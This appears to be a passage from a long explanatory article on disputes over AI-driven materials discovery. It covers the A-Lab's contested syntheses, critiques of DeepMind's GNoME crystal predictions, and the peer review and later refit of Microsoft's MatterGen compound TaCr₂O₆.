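Five of the disputed compounds are pyrochlores, a family that includes relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. Each of the five is an oxide of lead, antimony and a third metal (iron, indium, tin, zirconium or hafnium). In the predicted crystals, antimony and the third metal have separate positions. Spanish chemists had reported disordered versions of all five, in which the two metals share positions, in 1985 and 1986.

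For the tin compound, the calculated patterns of the ordered and disordered crystals are almost identical, so the critics could not point to a missing peak. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so exchanging them barely changes how the crystal scatters X-rays. Leeman and colleagues say the same of indium and hafnium. This is plausible for indium, which has 49 electrons, but harder to follow for hafnium, which has 72.

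The critics relied on indirect evidence instead. The dimensions of the A-Lab's crystals were close to those of the known disordered ones, within 0.3% for four of the compounds and 0.5% for the tin compound. A mixture of the known pyrochlore and leftover tin oxide could also explain the tin compound's pattern. Since known materials could explain the data, the critics saw no reason to suppose a new one.

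This argument about the burden of proof is sound, but it is not evidence that the tin and antimony are disordered. No peak on the chart will change the mind of a judge who doesn't accept that the burden lies with the claimant. Neutron diffraction or some other measurement might settle the question, but neither side reported one for these samples.

In another case, the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees, but ordering in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ would produce a new peak at 9.3. The deciding evidence was missing, like the unshown coin in Irving and colleagues' coin-toss example, but a slightly wider scan of the same powder would have provided it.

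The ordered structure of Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, one of the seven partial successes, would have been easier to detect because it would have given a very strong peak at 17.9 degrees. The measured pattern instead matched the disordered version, which another group had reported in 2003.

### The authors' case

By the time PRX Energy published the critique, Ceder's group had added to its LinkedIn defence. Leeman and colleagues quote the group as saying that the A-Lab could quickly prove that a substance could be made, and that human chemists would then improve the synthesis and study the material in detail. The group also said that the materials were new to the A-Lab. The critics answered that the data did not prove the substances could be made, and that the term "novel materials" in the title and abstract was highly misleading if "novel" meant only new to the A-Lab.

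The authors gave their fullest answer with the correction of 19 January 2026, which revised the article and its supplement. Their case has two main parts.

Szymanski and colleagues kept the rule about disorder in the methods and added a more general version to the main text, which counts a synthesis as successful if it forms either an ordered or a partially disordered version of the target. They point out that databases of calculated compounds have to represent every material as ordered, and they cite other researchers who interpreted such predictions in the same way. This is a strong argument if the A-Lab is meant to test whether a computer can choose a makeable composition and a robot can find a recipe for it. A chemist who follows the recipe for Mg₃NiO₄ will get a magnesium–nickel oxide in the right proportions, and it would be strange to record that as the same kind of failure as a crucible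 of unreacted powder.

The other part is a new analysis. The authors refitted all the original patterns by hand, using the measured data, whereas the critics had only plots to work from. For each sample they checked whether any known material could account for the peaks assigned to the target, and if one could, they compared the two fits. Leeman and colleagues had asked for this kind of test. In 36 of the 40 successes under review, the authors found they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. The other four were inconclusive because diffraction alone could not separate the target from known materials, and the authors removed them from the list of successes. Nature sent the re-analysis to reviewers, and it thanks them in the correction notice, along with the "correspondents" who had raised the concerns.

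The re-analysis also has limits. The claimants did it themselves, and only the reviewers checked their conclusions. The test was also weaker than the original, because the A-Lab was supposed to count a success when the target made up more than half of the powder, while the authors now showed that a good fit needed the target. They acknowledge that this does not imply high purity and that many samples contain prominent by-products.

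The threshold for success can change the verdict on Ba₂ZrSnO₆. Leeman and colleagues fitted the sample's diffraction pattern with four components. One, making up 21% of the powder, was a known disordered crystal with exactly the target's composition. If their fit is right, the A-Lab did make some of the compound, but far less than half of the powder was that compound. This is a failed attempt at a known material by the critics' standard, but it could count as a success under the looser test.

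### Why there are two different 36s

The critique examined 36 claimed successes and the correction upheld 36, but these were not the same 36 compounds. The critics started from 43 compounds and set aside the seven partial successes. The authors started from the same 43 but considered only what the robots had made, which left out two compounds that needed human help. They also dropped Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake and so was not new even to the A-Lab. Of the remaining 40, four were inconclusive, which left 36.

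| Group | Compounds | In the critique's 36 | In the correction's 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the robots, more than half of the powder | 33 | 33 | 29 to 33 |
| Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Made with human help | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Partial successes | 7 | 0 | 3 to 7 |
| Total | 43 | 36 | 36 |

The ranges depend on which four compounds were inconclusive, but in every case the correction's 36 must include at least three compounds that made up less than half of the powder, according to the original data.

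The revised success rate is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, down from 71%. Including the two compounds made with human help raises it to 67%. The share of individual recipes that produced their target fell from 37% to 30%.

Even a careful outsider could misread these figures. Dairaghi, a doctoral student in applied physics, wrote about the dispute for Northwestern University's Helix magazine and updated the article after the correction. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* gave the A-Lab a 12% misattribution rate, which is probably five compounds out of 41. But the A-Lab authors had called four of the five inconclusive rather than wrong, and had removed the fifth because of the training data.

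### Did the A-Lab make its targets?

The authors largely prevailed on this question, at least with Nature. They kept 36 of their original 41 successes, and the journal accepted the evidence after a second round of review. The critics had estimated that three of the 58 targets were correctly synthesized.

The result depends heavily on the disorder rule. For the iron pyrochlore, the authors say that the pattern can't be explained without the target, while the critics say that a known disordered crystal explains it. If the target may be disordered, both sides are describing the same substance and both are right. Allowing disorder therefore removes much of the apparent conflict between "36 of 40" and "no new materials".

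Some of the disagreement is not about disorder. For K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, Leeman and colleagues fitted the pattern with a known phosphate containing titanium but no chromium, plus chromium oxide, which accounted for every peak that the A-Lab's fit had missed. If they are right, at least some of the chromium never entered the phosphate, and the disorder rule cannot resolve the disagreement. They also cite a preprint by Yamamoto and co-workers that disputes the predicted structure of Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, finding that its layers stack in a different sequence.

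The critics were right that the original fits were poor. Ceder had accepted early on that a human could do better, and the authors eventually redid every fit by hand. In a passage added to the article, they acknowledged that the automated analysis may not identify mixtures conclusively, but maintained that it is generally reliable about the main ingredient. The 18 fits from 2023 were weak evidence even if the software had reached the right answer, and the good fits to 36 patterns in 2026 do not change that.

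Neither Nature's notice nor Dairaghi's updated article includes a response from Palgrave or Schoop to the correction, so it is unclear whether they accept the 36.

### Were the atoms ordered as predicted?

The critics won this point, though mostly by showing that evidence for the predicted order was missing. The diffraction patterns for Mg₃NiO₄ and Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ are direct evidence against that order. Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ is a similar case. Ordering should raise one of its peaks from 33% to 59% of the height of the strongest peak, but the measured peak was much lower than 59%. For most of the other compounds, the data are not enough to tell whether the structure is ordered. The authors no longer rely on order for any of the successes they claim, so they have in effect withdrawn the claim that the compounds are ordered, without conceding each case.

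At least one compound, KNaTi₂(PO₅)₂, may be ordered after all. Leeman and colleagues thought the A-Lab had probably made a known disordered version of it. In their revised supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list a 1991 study that used neutrons as well as X-rays on a compound with almost the same composition, and found its sodium and potassium mostly or completely ordered. The prediction of order could well be correct, but it would not count as a discovery, because the 1991 study came more than thirty years before the A-Lab paper.

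### Was anything new to science?

The critics prevailed almost completely on this point. The authors took "novel" out of the title and replaced the statement that 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports with one saying that earlier reports exist of "the same or closely related compositions for many targets". They also changed "materials-discovery platform" to "materials-synthesis platform" in a heading, and "discover novel materials" to "synthesize materials" in a description of the workflow.

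The authors describe the original claims as "subject to misinterpretation", but other evidence besides the handbook search counts against reading "new" as new to the platform. Szymanski and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the target materials "have no experimental reports", which refers to the scientific literature. Berkeley Lab's comparison with the months a human researcher needs to create one new material would also make little sense if the compounds were new only to the software.

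The most telling evidence comes from the claimants' own revised supplement, which lists earlier literature on the targets. It cites a previous report of the same or a related composition for 38 of the 42 compounds that it does not class as failures, a group that includes the four inconclusive ones. For Mg₃NiO₄, it cites a 1992 study of the magnesium–nickel oxide series that covers this exact composition. For the five pyrochlores, it cites reports from 1985 and 1986.

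At most 38 of the materials were already known, because a related composition is not always the same material. K₄MgFe₃(PO₄)₅, for instance, had been known since 2008, but with a different symmetry from the predicted structure. If the A-Lab had made the predicted form, it would have been a new structure of a known composition. Leeman and colleagues thought the fit was far too poor to show that the lab had made it.

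The authors found no earlier report for the remaining four, CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. If the A-Lab discovered any new compounds, they are probably among these, but the evidence published for them in 2023 was some of the weakest. Leeman and colleagues called the fits for the two tungsten compounds so poor as to be meaningless, and said much the same of the manganese phosphate. The pattern predicted for the calcium–nickel phosphate is almost identical to that of a known compound that contains no calcium.

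CaFe₂P₂O₉, the one compound in which the critics found no fault, came closest to being an undisputed discovery. The A-Lab had made it by May 2023, when the team submitted its paper. Later that year, mineralogists reported the same compound as a new mineral, crocobelonite, so by the critics' standard it was no longer new when Nature published the A-Lab paper in November. The prediction still succeeded, because the Materials Project had listed the compound before anyone reported finding it.

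## The dispute over DeepMind's 2.2 million predicted crystals

On 29 November 2023, Nature published both the A-Lab paper and a Google DeepMind paper about GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), an AI system that had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. The A-Lab dispute was about 43 powders with published diffraction patterns, but almost none of GNoME's crystals had a powder to measure. Outside chemists therefore had to judge the list of predictions, and they could read only a tiny part of it.

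### How GNoME built the list

GNoME is a neural network that treats a crystal as a graph of connected atoms and estimates how stable it is. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, DeepMind's announcement (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), describes two ways of generating candidates. One produces structures similar to known crystals, and the other starts more randomly from chemical formulas. The network selects candidates that look stable, the team checks them with DFT, and the results become training data for the next round. This process raised the discovery rate from under 10% to over 80%. That rate measures agreement with DFT, not with laboratory results, so it depends on DFT's assumption that every crystal is ordered.

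All 2.2 million crystals lie below the convex hull as it stood before the project. But when the hull is recalculated to include GNoME's own predictions, about 380,000 lie on it, and the other 1.8 million should in principle break down into more stable materials.

DeepMind's announcement called all 2.2 million crystals a "discovery", equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge, and the Nature paper claimed "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". Both comparisons are with earlier computer searches. According to Merchant and Cubuk, GNoME raised the number of known stable crystals from 48,000 to 421,000, almost a ninefold increase, but the 48,000 already included predicted crystals. Only about 20,000 came from experiments, and the other 28,000 were predictions from about a decade of computational work. At 2,800 a year, 2.2 million predictions would take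 786 years, which is probably the source of the 800-year figure.

### What the critics examined

The main critique came in April 2024 from two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, proposed that a predicted material should be credible, novel and useful. A credible compound is one that chemists could make, and a novel one is more than a trivial extension of known compounds. They found "scant evidence" of any that met all three criteria. They published the article in *Chemistry of Materials* and disclosed that Seshadri is one of the journal's executive editors.

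They read the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in the GNoME Explorer, a searchable archive within the Materials Project, looking for obvious problems. They also drew ten entries at random from DeepMind's full list of 384,870 stable structures, and used the whole list for their counts of radioactive elements and crystal symmetries.

### What a reader can check with a periodic table

The full list includes 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, nearly 5% of the total. These elements are radioactive and extremely scarce. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, yet about 6,754 entries contain it. Cheetham and Seshadri found another 23,529 entries with technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together the two groups make up about 11% of the list.

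Anyone who downloads the list can repeat this count without trusting either side. The count supports a fair objection to the announcement's phrase "technologically viable materials", and the problem was easy to avoid, since the A-Lab team had removed radioactive elements from its own targets. But an actinium compound may be just as stable as GNoME predicts. Removing all 41,667 entries would still leave the total at about eight times the earlier 48,000, so the easiest point to check barely affects the main claim.

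Some formulas also look wrong to a non-chemist. Robert Palgrave, one of the A-Lab's critics, gave H₂O₁₁ as an example in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, and said that most high school students would notice it. Cheetham and Seshadri's example is TbSmF₃₀. Terbium and samarium ions normally carry three positive charges each, so together they balance only six fluoride ions. The predicted structure holds much of the surplus fluorine as fluorine molecules. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that the error arises because the energy of a gas is hard to calculate. Neither they nor Palgrave counted how many such formulas there are.

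### What takes a chemist

The more serious objection is that many entries depend on similar metals occupying separate sites in the crystal. One entry, Tb₁₆HoEr₃Ir₁₂, combines iridium with terbium, holmium and erbium, three rare earths with very similar chemistry. If the three share sites at random, the formula amounts to 20 rare-earth atoms for every 12 of iridium, or five to three. Chemists already know compounds with this ratio for almost every rare earth. The repeating unit of the terbium version, Tb₅Ir₃, measures 10.905 by 6.299 ångströms, and that of GNoME's prediction measures 10.92 by 6.38.

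A non-expert can follow the arithmetic, but has to take it on trust that the rare-earth ions will not settle into an ordered arrangement. Cheetham and Seshadri call disorder a "virtual certainty" in a similar compound of terbium and samarium, because the two ions have the same charge and almost the same size. They base their argument on long experience with other compounds, and did not make these compounds to check.

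They did find a way to check the whole list for artificial ordering. Ordering tends to lower a crystal's symmetry, so artificial ordering should produce too many low-symmetry crystals. Crystallographers classify crystals by symmetry into 230 space groups. The four most common groups in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry, and they contain about 35% of the entries. Among the 24 most common groups in the ICSD, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it contains about 1% of the structures.

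This is the best statistical evidence in the critique because it covers every entry. But it is indirect and doesn't show which entries are wrong, and some of the gap may exist because GNoME explored more complicated compounds than chemists usually make.

### How much the sample can show

Cheetham and Seshadri wrote that they had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds" in the listings, although they expected some existed. How strongly this suggests that such compounds are rare depends on how many entries they examined and how they chose them.

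Suppose a share p of the list consists of strikingly novel compounds. The probability that n entries drawn at random include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that an empty sample still allows with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 250 random entries, p is about 1.2%, so the 384,870 could include up to about 4,600 finds. That rate would reflect badly on the list, but 4,600 new compounds would still be an extraordinary result for any laboratory.

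The 1.2% bound does not hold here because the 250 entries were not drawn at random. They were the first 250 in an archive that holds about half a percent of the full list, and nothing shows that the archive or its opening entries are typical. The first 250 could contain none of the best predictions, however many exist elsewhere. Cheetham and Seshadri describe this part of their work as selective, although their introduction refers to "a small, randomized subset" of both listings. They did not publish a verdict on each entry.

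Only the ten entries from the full list were chosen at random. With a sample of ten, the upper bound on the share of strikingly novel compounds is about 26%, so finding none is compatible with almost 100,000 of them in the full list.

Whether the sample contained any novel compounds depends on what counts as novel. One of the ten, Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, has a well-known structure but apparently a new combination of elements. Cheetham and Seshadri called it "impressive" that the method could find new compositions of this kind. If that entry counts as a find, the 95% interval for one success in ten runs from about 0.3% to 45%, or roughly 1,000 to 170,000 compounds.

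The same ten entries are much better evidence for another of their claims, that a large fraction of the list uses structures already in the ICSD. They found a known structural relative for all ten. If a share q of the list has such a relative, the probability that all ten do is q¹⁰, so q is at least 74% with the same confidence. This assumes their matches are right, and some took expertise. They had to treat hafnium, zirconium and niobium as interchangeable to recognise Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, which reduces its formula to that of a known compound, Zr₄Ir₂N.

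### How many would be disordered

In 2025, Johannes Margraf's group at the University of Bayreuth and its collaborators used another AI model to estimate the extent of the ordering problem (Jakob et al.). They trained a classifier on ICSD records to predict from a formula alone whether different elements would share sites. It was right for 90% of the held-out ICSD compounds. Applied to GNoME, it predicted disorder in 80% to 84% of the entries, depending on the confidence threshold for calling a compound disordered. This estimate covers a release of 554,054 structures within 1 meV of the hull, a larger set than the 380,000 in DeepMind's announcement.

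At the stricter setting, the classifier wrongly labelled just under 5% of the ordered ICSD test compounds as disordered. If a is this false-alarm rate and f is the share that the classifier calls disordered, the true share is at least

(f − a) / (1 − a).

With f = 0.80 and a = 0.05, the minimum is 79%. But the false-alarm rate may be much higher for GNoME, whose compounds differ greatly from those in the ICSD. If it were 50%, the minimum would fall to 60%. Jakob and colleagues attach "a significant degree of uncertainty" to the estimate for this reason.

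They also tried the classifier on compounds from the two disputes. It predicted disorder in nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten random entries, and in 16 of 23 A-Lab products for which disordered versions were already known. These results are encouraging, but critics had already judged all of these compounds to be disordered, so the checks can show how often the classifier misses disorder but not how often it predicts disorder in an ordered compound.

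A disordered compound may still be new. Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, used symmetry to search the ICSD for known disordered crystals that could correspond to ordered predictions. They found a match for 21 of 35 A-Lab products, but for 367 of 50,000 GNoME structures, or 0.73%. They consider the GNoME figure a lower bound on disorder, because chemists have barely explored many of GNoME's combinations of elements, so the disordered version may not be on record.

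The 0.73% and Cheetham and Seshadri's ten matches out of ten come from searches with different rules. Cheetham and Seshadri counted a known structure as a match even if it was made of different elements, whereas Yamazaki and colleagues took the elements into account. Together, the results most likely mean that most of GNoME's structures are already known, but most of its combinations of elements are not in the records.

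### The replies

DeepMind told 404 Media in April 2024 that it stood by "all claims" in the GNoME paper. It added that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that using known structures with different elements was part of the design. On the last point, DeepMind accepted one of the critics' main findings but denied that it was a fault.

According to Merchant and Cubuk, outside teams had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. DeepMind found these matches by searching the literature after completing its predictions. They are good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. They are also awkward examples of AI discovery, since chemists made the crystals without GNoME.

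The 736 also don't contradict the critics' failure to find anything. Even if all of them are on the stable list, they make up only 0.19% of it, and a random sample of 250 would include none of them about 62% of the time.

In *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a rough guess about the rest. Their models classified 92,310 of the 554,054 structures, or 17%, as likely to be makeable. They also tested the models on 17 GNoME candidates that matched crystals already in the ICSD. The models classified only 11 of these as likely to be makeable, so they probably miss many compounds that chemists could make.

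Members of the GNoME team have made crystals in the laboratory. In *Efficient Exploratory Synthesis of Quaternary Cesium Chlorides Guided by In Silico Predictions*, Miura, Aykol and colleagues (2024) chose targets within one family of caesium chlorides by their calculated stability and the availability of ingredients. They made one new compound, Cs₂LiIrCl₆, and found new crystal forms of two others. They used both neutron and X-ray diffraction and reported their failed attempts. This work meets the demand for evidence from real samples far better than the 736 matches do, but three results in one chemical family provide little evidence about 380,000 predictions.

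Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a co-author of both the GNoME paper and the announcement, has since spoken more cautiously. In Latitude Media's *Can AI revolutionize materials discovery?*, from September 2024, Cubuk, then still at DeepMind, was asked what AI had tangibly achieved in materials and answered, "I think not a whole lot". Cubuk was referring mainly to materials in commercial products, and thought simulations and machine learning were at least making useful predictions. On this view, the list is a guide to what chemists might try, and experiments will always have to validate it. The 2023 announcement had also called machine-learning tools "guides for experimentation", though its headline was about millions of new materials discovered.

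By late 2025, Cubuk had left to co-found Periodic Labs, a company that combines AI with its own laboratory. In Latitude Media's *Inside a $300 million bet on AI for materials discovery*, Cubuk said that even a very intelligent model "can't discover things unless you make trials".

### Facts and definitions

Part of the dispute is about the word "material". Cheetham and Seshadri hold that a compound becomes a material only when it shows some use, so by their definition GNoME had produced a list of proposed compounds and no materials. They also object that DeepMind's total ignores polymers, glasses, composites and other large classes of material. DeepMind could reasonably answer that databases of inorganic crystals routinely call their entries materials. No experiment would settle this disagreement over the word, which would remain even if every prediction were correct.

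The word "discovery" raises the same difficulty. Das, a researcher whom Helix (2026) interviewed, uses it only for something that someone has made and validated. By that standard, the 2.2 million predicted crystals were not discoveries. Cubuk's later remark is consistent with this view.

The critics' standard for "novel" is less obviously right. They dismiss many entries as "trivial adaptations of known materials", but replacing one element with a similar one can matter a great deal. Cubuk's example to Latitude Media was a family of superconductors. The first contained lanthanum, and a version with yttrium instead was the first to work above the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The critics' objection is stronger for entries whose metals are probably disordered, because the predicted arrangement may never form.

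Experiments could answer whether particular metals will order, but hardly anyone has run them. On present evidence, the critics are probably right about most of the rare-earth examples, and the symmetry counts suggest that the problem is widespread. But the critics did not show that novel compounds are rare in the list, and they conceded that GNoME's overall compositions were credible and its underlying approach sound.

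DeepMind's claim of 380,000 stable crystals is defensible if "stable" means stable according to DFT. Its claim to have multiplied the number of "technologically viable" materials is stronger, and the evidence doesn't support it. DeepMind's announcement included 528 possible lithium-ion conductors, which might improve batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri found the examples in the Nature paper encouraging but doubted their usefulness, because such compounds contain elements like tellurium and iodine that let lithium move easily but tend to break down in a battery.

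In its statement to 404 Media, DeepMind claimed orders of magnitude more "candidate materials", which is easier to defend than the original wording. But Aykol (2024), another GNoME author, still advertised more than 400,000 "new stable inorganic materials" in slides from October of that year.

### How the press treated each side

The launch coverage mostly repeated DeepMind's wording. TechRadar's *Google's AI powerhouse finds millions of new crystals* added in its headline that the crystals "could change the fate of humanity forever". The Next Web (2023) reported that GNoME had "discovered hundreds of thousands" of stable materials in a year. Even in the specialist press, a caption in Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI* credited the algorithm with discovering more than two million "structures", though that word was more precise than "materials".

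Some outlets exaggerated the critique in turn. The Stack wrote that the two professors had "ruthlessly dismissed" DeepMind's claim and had hinted that the AI had effectively hallucinated many of the materials, but Cheetham and Seshadri had called the work "an exciting advance". The Stack also discussed ChatGPT's failings at some length, although GNoME is not a language model.

404 Media did more to represent both sides. It interviewed Cheetham, Seshadri, Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, another of the A-Lab's critics, and printed DeepMind's reply. It reported that Cheetham and Seshadri had taken a random sample of the 380,000 structures and that none had passed their test, but it left out that the sample contained ten entries. A reader with no knowledge of chemistry could have used the sample size to judge how strong that evidence was.

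The University of Bayreuth's press release *New Study Reveals Limitations of AI-Based Material Prediction* (2025) said that disorder probably affected more than 80% of the materials in one database. It omitted the estimate's main caveat, that the classifier was working on compounds unlike those it had been trained on.

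## MatterGen: referees who knew of the earlier critique

The A-Lab's critics had posted their analysis as a preprint by the time Nature's referees assessed MatterGen, a Microsoft system that designs crystals. One referee cited the preprint and pressed the MatterGen team to answer it. The published reports and replies show how the referees used the critique and what they still overlooked.

### Generating a crystal to order

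GNoME proposed large numbers of crystals, and chemists then had to look for useful ones. MatterGen's users can instead request crystals with a specified property. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, describe it as a diffusion model, a kind of AI also used to generate images. To train it, they gradually corrupted known crystals by blanking out the elements, scattering the atoms and distorting the repeating unit, and a neural network learned to reverse these changes. To generate a crystal, MatterGen starts from a random arrangement and refines it in 1,000 small steps. Its 607,683 training structures were all ordered, and so are the crystals it generates.

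To aim for a property, the team trains the network further on crystals for which that property has been calculated. At each step the network then computes two corrections, s(c) for a crystal with the target property c and s for a crystal of any kind. MatterGen applies

2s(c) − s,

which exaggerates the difference that the target makes. For bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression, the team had only about 5,000 labelled examples.

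Zeni and colleagues count a generated structure as a success if it is stable, unique and new. A structure is stable if it is within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the convex hull, unique if it differs from MatterGen's other outputs, and new if it matches nothing in a reference collection of 850,384 ordered and 117,652 disordered crystals. Much of the case for MatterGen depends on novelty. In its announcement, Microsoft says MatterGen's key advantage over screening known candidates is that it can "access the full space of unknown materials".

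### One powder from 32,768 candidates

For the laboratory demonstration, the team generated 8,192 structures for each of four target bulk moduli: 50, 100, 150 and 200 gigapascals (GPa). The supplement to *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025) describes how they filtered these. Keeping only oxides left 7,919, and a quick stability estimate left 2,196. Removing duplicates and known structures left 551. Further stability checks left 75, from which experts chose four to make.

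One attempt worked. The team milled chromium with tantalum oxide and heated the mixture, finally at 1,500 °C for 36 hours. They identified the product as TaCr₂O₆, which MatterGen had generated for the 200 GPa target. The tantalum and chromium shared sites at random, whereas MatterGen's structure had them on separate sites. Zeni and colleagues disclosed this and called the product a disordered version of the prediction.

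They then pressed a diamond tip into the sample at four places and estimated its bulk modulus at between 141 and 169 GPa. According to the paper's abstract, the result was within 20% of the target. The highest estimate is 16% below the target, but the average, 158 GPa, is 21% below it. The authors preferred the highest estimate because the sample was probably not fully compact, which would make the other readings too low. This argument is reasonable, but the 20% figure depends on it. The Decoder misreported the figure, saying that the properties of this "new material" had matched the AI's predictions about 80 percent of the time.

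### The first round of review

The first manuscript the referees read contained no experiment. The *Peer Review File* has three reports on it. In their replies, the authors describe referee 1 as a specialist in magnets, referee 2 in diffusion models, and referee 3 in AI materials discovery.

Referee 2 studied the mathematics of the diffusion model closely enough to find a missing minus sign. The referee had no concerns about data or methodology and supported publication, subject to eleven questions and suggestions, none of which was about whether the generated crystals were new to chemistry.

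Referee 1 came closer to the problem, noticing that MatterGen produced many crystals with very low symmetry, as Cheetham and Seshadri had found in GNoME's list. The referee suspected that the calculated energy left something out, and also asked how the authors distinguished closely related compounds, such as those that differ only in which elements occupy which sites.

Referee 3 opposed publication in Nature and doubted that even a major revision would be enough. Part of the objection was that counting only structures on or below the hull, instead of allowing 0.1 electronvolts above it, would reduce the number of stable structures by a factor of 6 or 25, depending on the reference data. Referee 3 also pointed out that nobody had made any of the materials. On novelty, the referee cited Leeman and colleagues and wrote that checking for a match in a database was "certainly not enough".

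Referee 3 thus raised an opposing argument without having to construct it. An AI specialist could apply Leeman and colleagues' point about known disordered crystals to MatterGen without refitting a diffraction pattern.

### The revised novelty test

The MatterGen team responded by synthesizing TaCr₂O₆ and adding the disordered ICSD crystals to their reference collection. They also wrote a program that checks whether an ordered structure is one possible arrangement of a disordered one.

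When the program compares two ordered structures, it first has to decide which elements could share sites. It allows elements a and b to do so if

|χₐ − χ_b| ≤ 1 and 2|rₐ − r_b| / (rₐ + r_b) < 0.3,

where χ is electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts electrons) and r is atomic radius. About 95% of the element pairs that share sites in the ICSD's disordered crystals meet both conditions. The program then blends the interchangeable elements in one structure and checks whether the other structure fits the blend. If the known crystal is already disordered, it skips the blending and checks the fit directly.

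The team tested the program on 24,256 ordered versions of 1,196 disordered alloys. The program matched every version to the alloy it came from and to no other. The team acknowledges that this result may overstate the program's accuracy, because few of the alloys shared a formula, so there was little chance of a false match.

The stricter test lowered MatterGen's scores, in one case drastically.

| Result | Standard test | Test allowing for disorder |
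|---|---|---|
| Share of generated structures that are new | 68% | 61% |
| Stable, unique and new structures with bulk modulus above 400 GPa | 114 | 106 |
| Stable, unique and new structures generated for high magnetic density | 248 | 59 |

The earlier critique led the authors to withdraw about three quarters of the magnet candidates before publication, which did not happen with the A-Lab or GNoME.

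The program compares an ordered structure with other ordered structures only if they have exactly the same formula. For disordered crystals, it allows each element's proportion to differ by up to 10%. The supplement calls it an "open question" whether crystals of the same elements in different proportions are different materials, and says the authors chose to treat them as different.

### The second and third rounds

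Referees 1, 2 and 3 were satisfied with the revision. Referee 3 wrote that the authors had addressed the main concerns "very well", listed the additional novelty metrics among the improvements, and now supported publication. Referee 3's report does not discuss the 10% limit or whether TaCr₂O₆ itself was new.

The new experiment also brought in a new judge, referee 4, whom the authors label a specialist in synthesis and characterization. Referee 4's first point concerned electric charge. The six oxygen ions in TaCr₂O₆ carry a total charge of −12. If each chromium ion has its usual charge of +3, the tantalum ion must have a charge of +6, which is not a stable state for tantalum.

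The authors replied with X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, which identifies the charges of atoms near a sample's surface. They found tantalum at +5 and chromium at both +3 and +4. The charges balance if half of the chromium is at +4, but their analysis does not give the proportions.

Referee 4 also commented on the three failed targets. Another group had already made one of them, Cr₂MoO₆, under high pressure and reported it in 1978. The authors explained that the ICSD did not contain this compound, so their program had classed it as novel, and they added a citation. Referee 4 thought that another target, LaMoO₄, would need lanthanum in an unstable state, and that the third, Mn₃NiO₆, would naturally form a different compound, as it had. The authors agreed that both explanations were plausible but had not analysed the failed samples further. They also supplied the milling details referee 4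 had requested.

In the last round, referee 4 objected that chromium in the +4 oxidation state is uncommon and asked why the team had not tried other compositions. The authors pointed to chromium dioxide, a well-known compound that contains chromium in that state and has the same basic structure as their product. They said they had wanted to make just one compound as a proof of concept, and added that phrase to the abstract and main text. Referee 4's reports contain no explicit recommendation for or against publication. Nature published the paper on 16 January 2025.

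### Juelsholt's refit

*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* argues that the TaCr₂O₆ powder was neither new nor TaCr₂O₆. Mikkel Juelsholt, a chemist at Humboldt University of Berlin, presented the critique at a seminar in Liverpool in November 2025 and published it in *Materials Horizons* on 20 April 2026.

Chemists first reported a tantalum–chromium oxide with equal amounts of the two metals, TaCrO₄, in 1971, and another group solved its structure in 1972. The metals share sites at random in the structure of rutile, a mineral form of titanium dioxide. The MatterGen team's product has the same structure, and its repeating unit is almost the same width and about 0.6% longer. The two published structures look different at first because they are drawn in different orientations, but they line up when one is rotated by 90 degrees.

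The 1972 structure is in the ICSD and in MatterGen's reference collection. Juelsholt attributes the missed match partly to software that cannot recognize the same crystal when it is drawn in different ways. The 10% limit is a simpler explanation. Tantalum makes up one in nine of the atoms in TaCr₂O₆ and one in six in TaCrO₄, which is 50% more. The program would therefore not have compared the two, however well it handles rotations.

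Juelsholt then refitted the diffraction pattern, which the MatterGen team had made public. The A-Lab's critics had to reconstruct the data from published plots, but Juelsholt could use the original measurements and the settings file from the original fit.

| | Zeni and colleagues | Juelsholt |
|---|---|---|
| Main ingredient | Ta₀.₃₃Cr₀.₆₇O₂ (TaCr₂O₆) | Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ |
| Leftover chromium oxide, by weight | 2% | 10% |
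| Atomic vibration | Zero | Adjusted to fit the data |
| Chi-squared | 3.596 | 1.508 |

Chi-squared compares the misfit with what random measurement noise alone would produce, so a value near 1 is ideal. The more serious problem is the vibration. Atoms in a real crystal always move, and the movement weakens the peaks, especially at wide angles. A standard model multiplies each peak's height by

exp(−2B sin²θ / λ²),

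where B measures the vibration, and θ and λ are the same as in Bragg's law. With copper X-rays and a B of 1 square ångström, a peak at 90 degrees loses about a third of its height. Setting B to zero removes the effect altogether, which Juelsholt calls impossible.

The error matters because chemists also infer the composition from peak heights. A tantalum atom has 73 electrons and a chromium atom 24, so tantalum scatters X-rays much more strongly. A wrong proportion of tantalum can therefore offset an error in the modelled vibration, and the peaks will still fit. According to the supplement, the MatterGen team built the model with 33% tantalum and 67% chromium, with no mention of letting the software vary those figures. If they stayed fixed, the team could only check whether that composition fits the data acceptably, not measure the composition from the fit.

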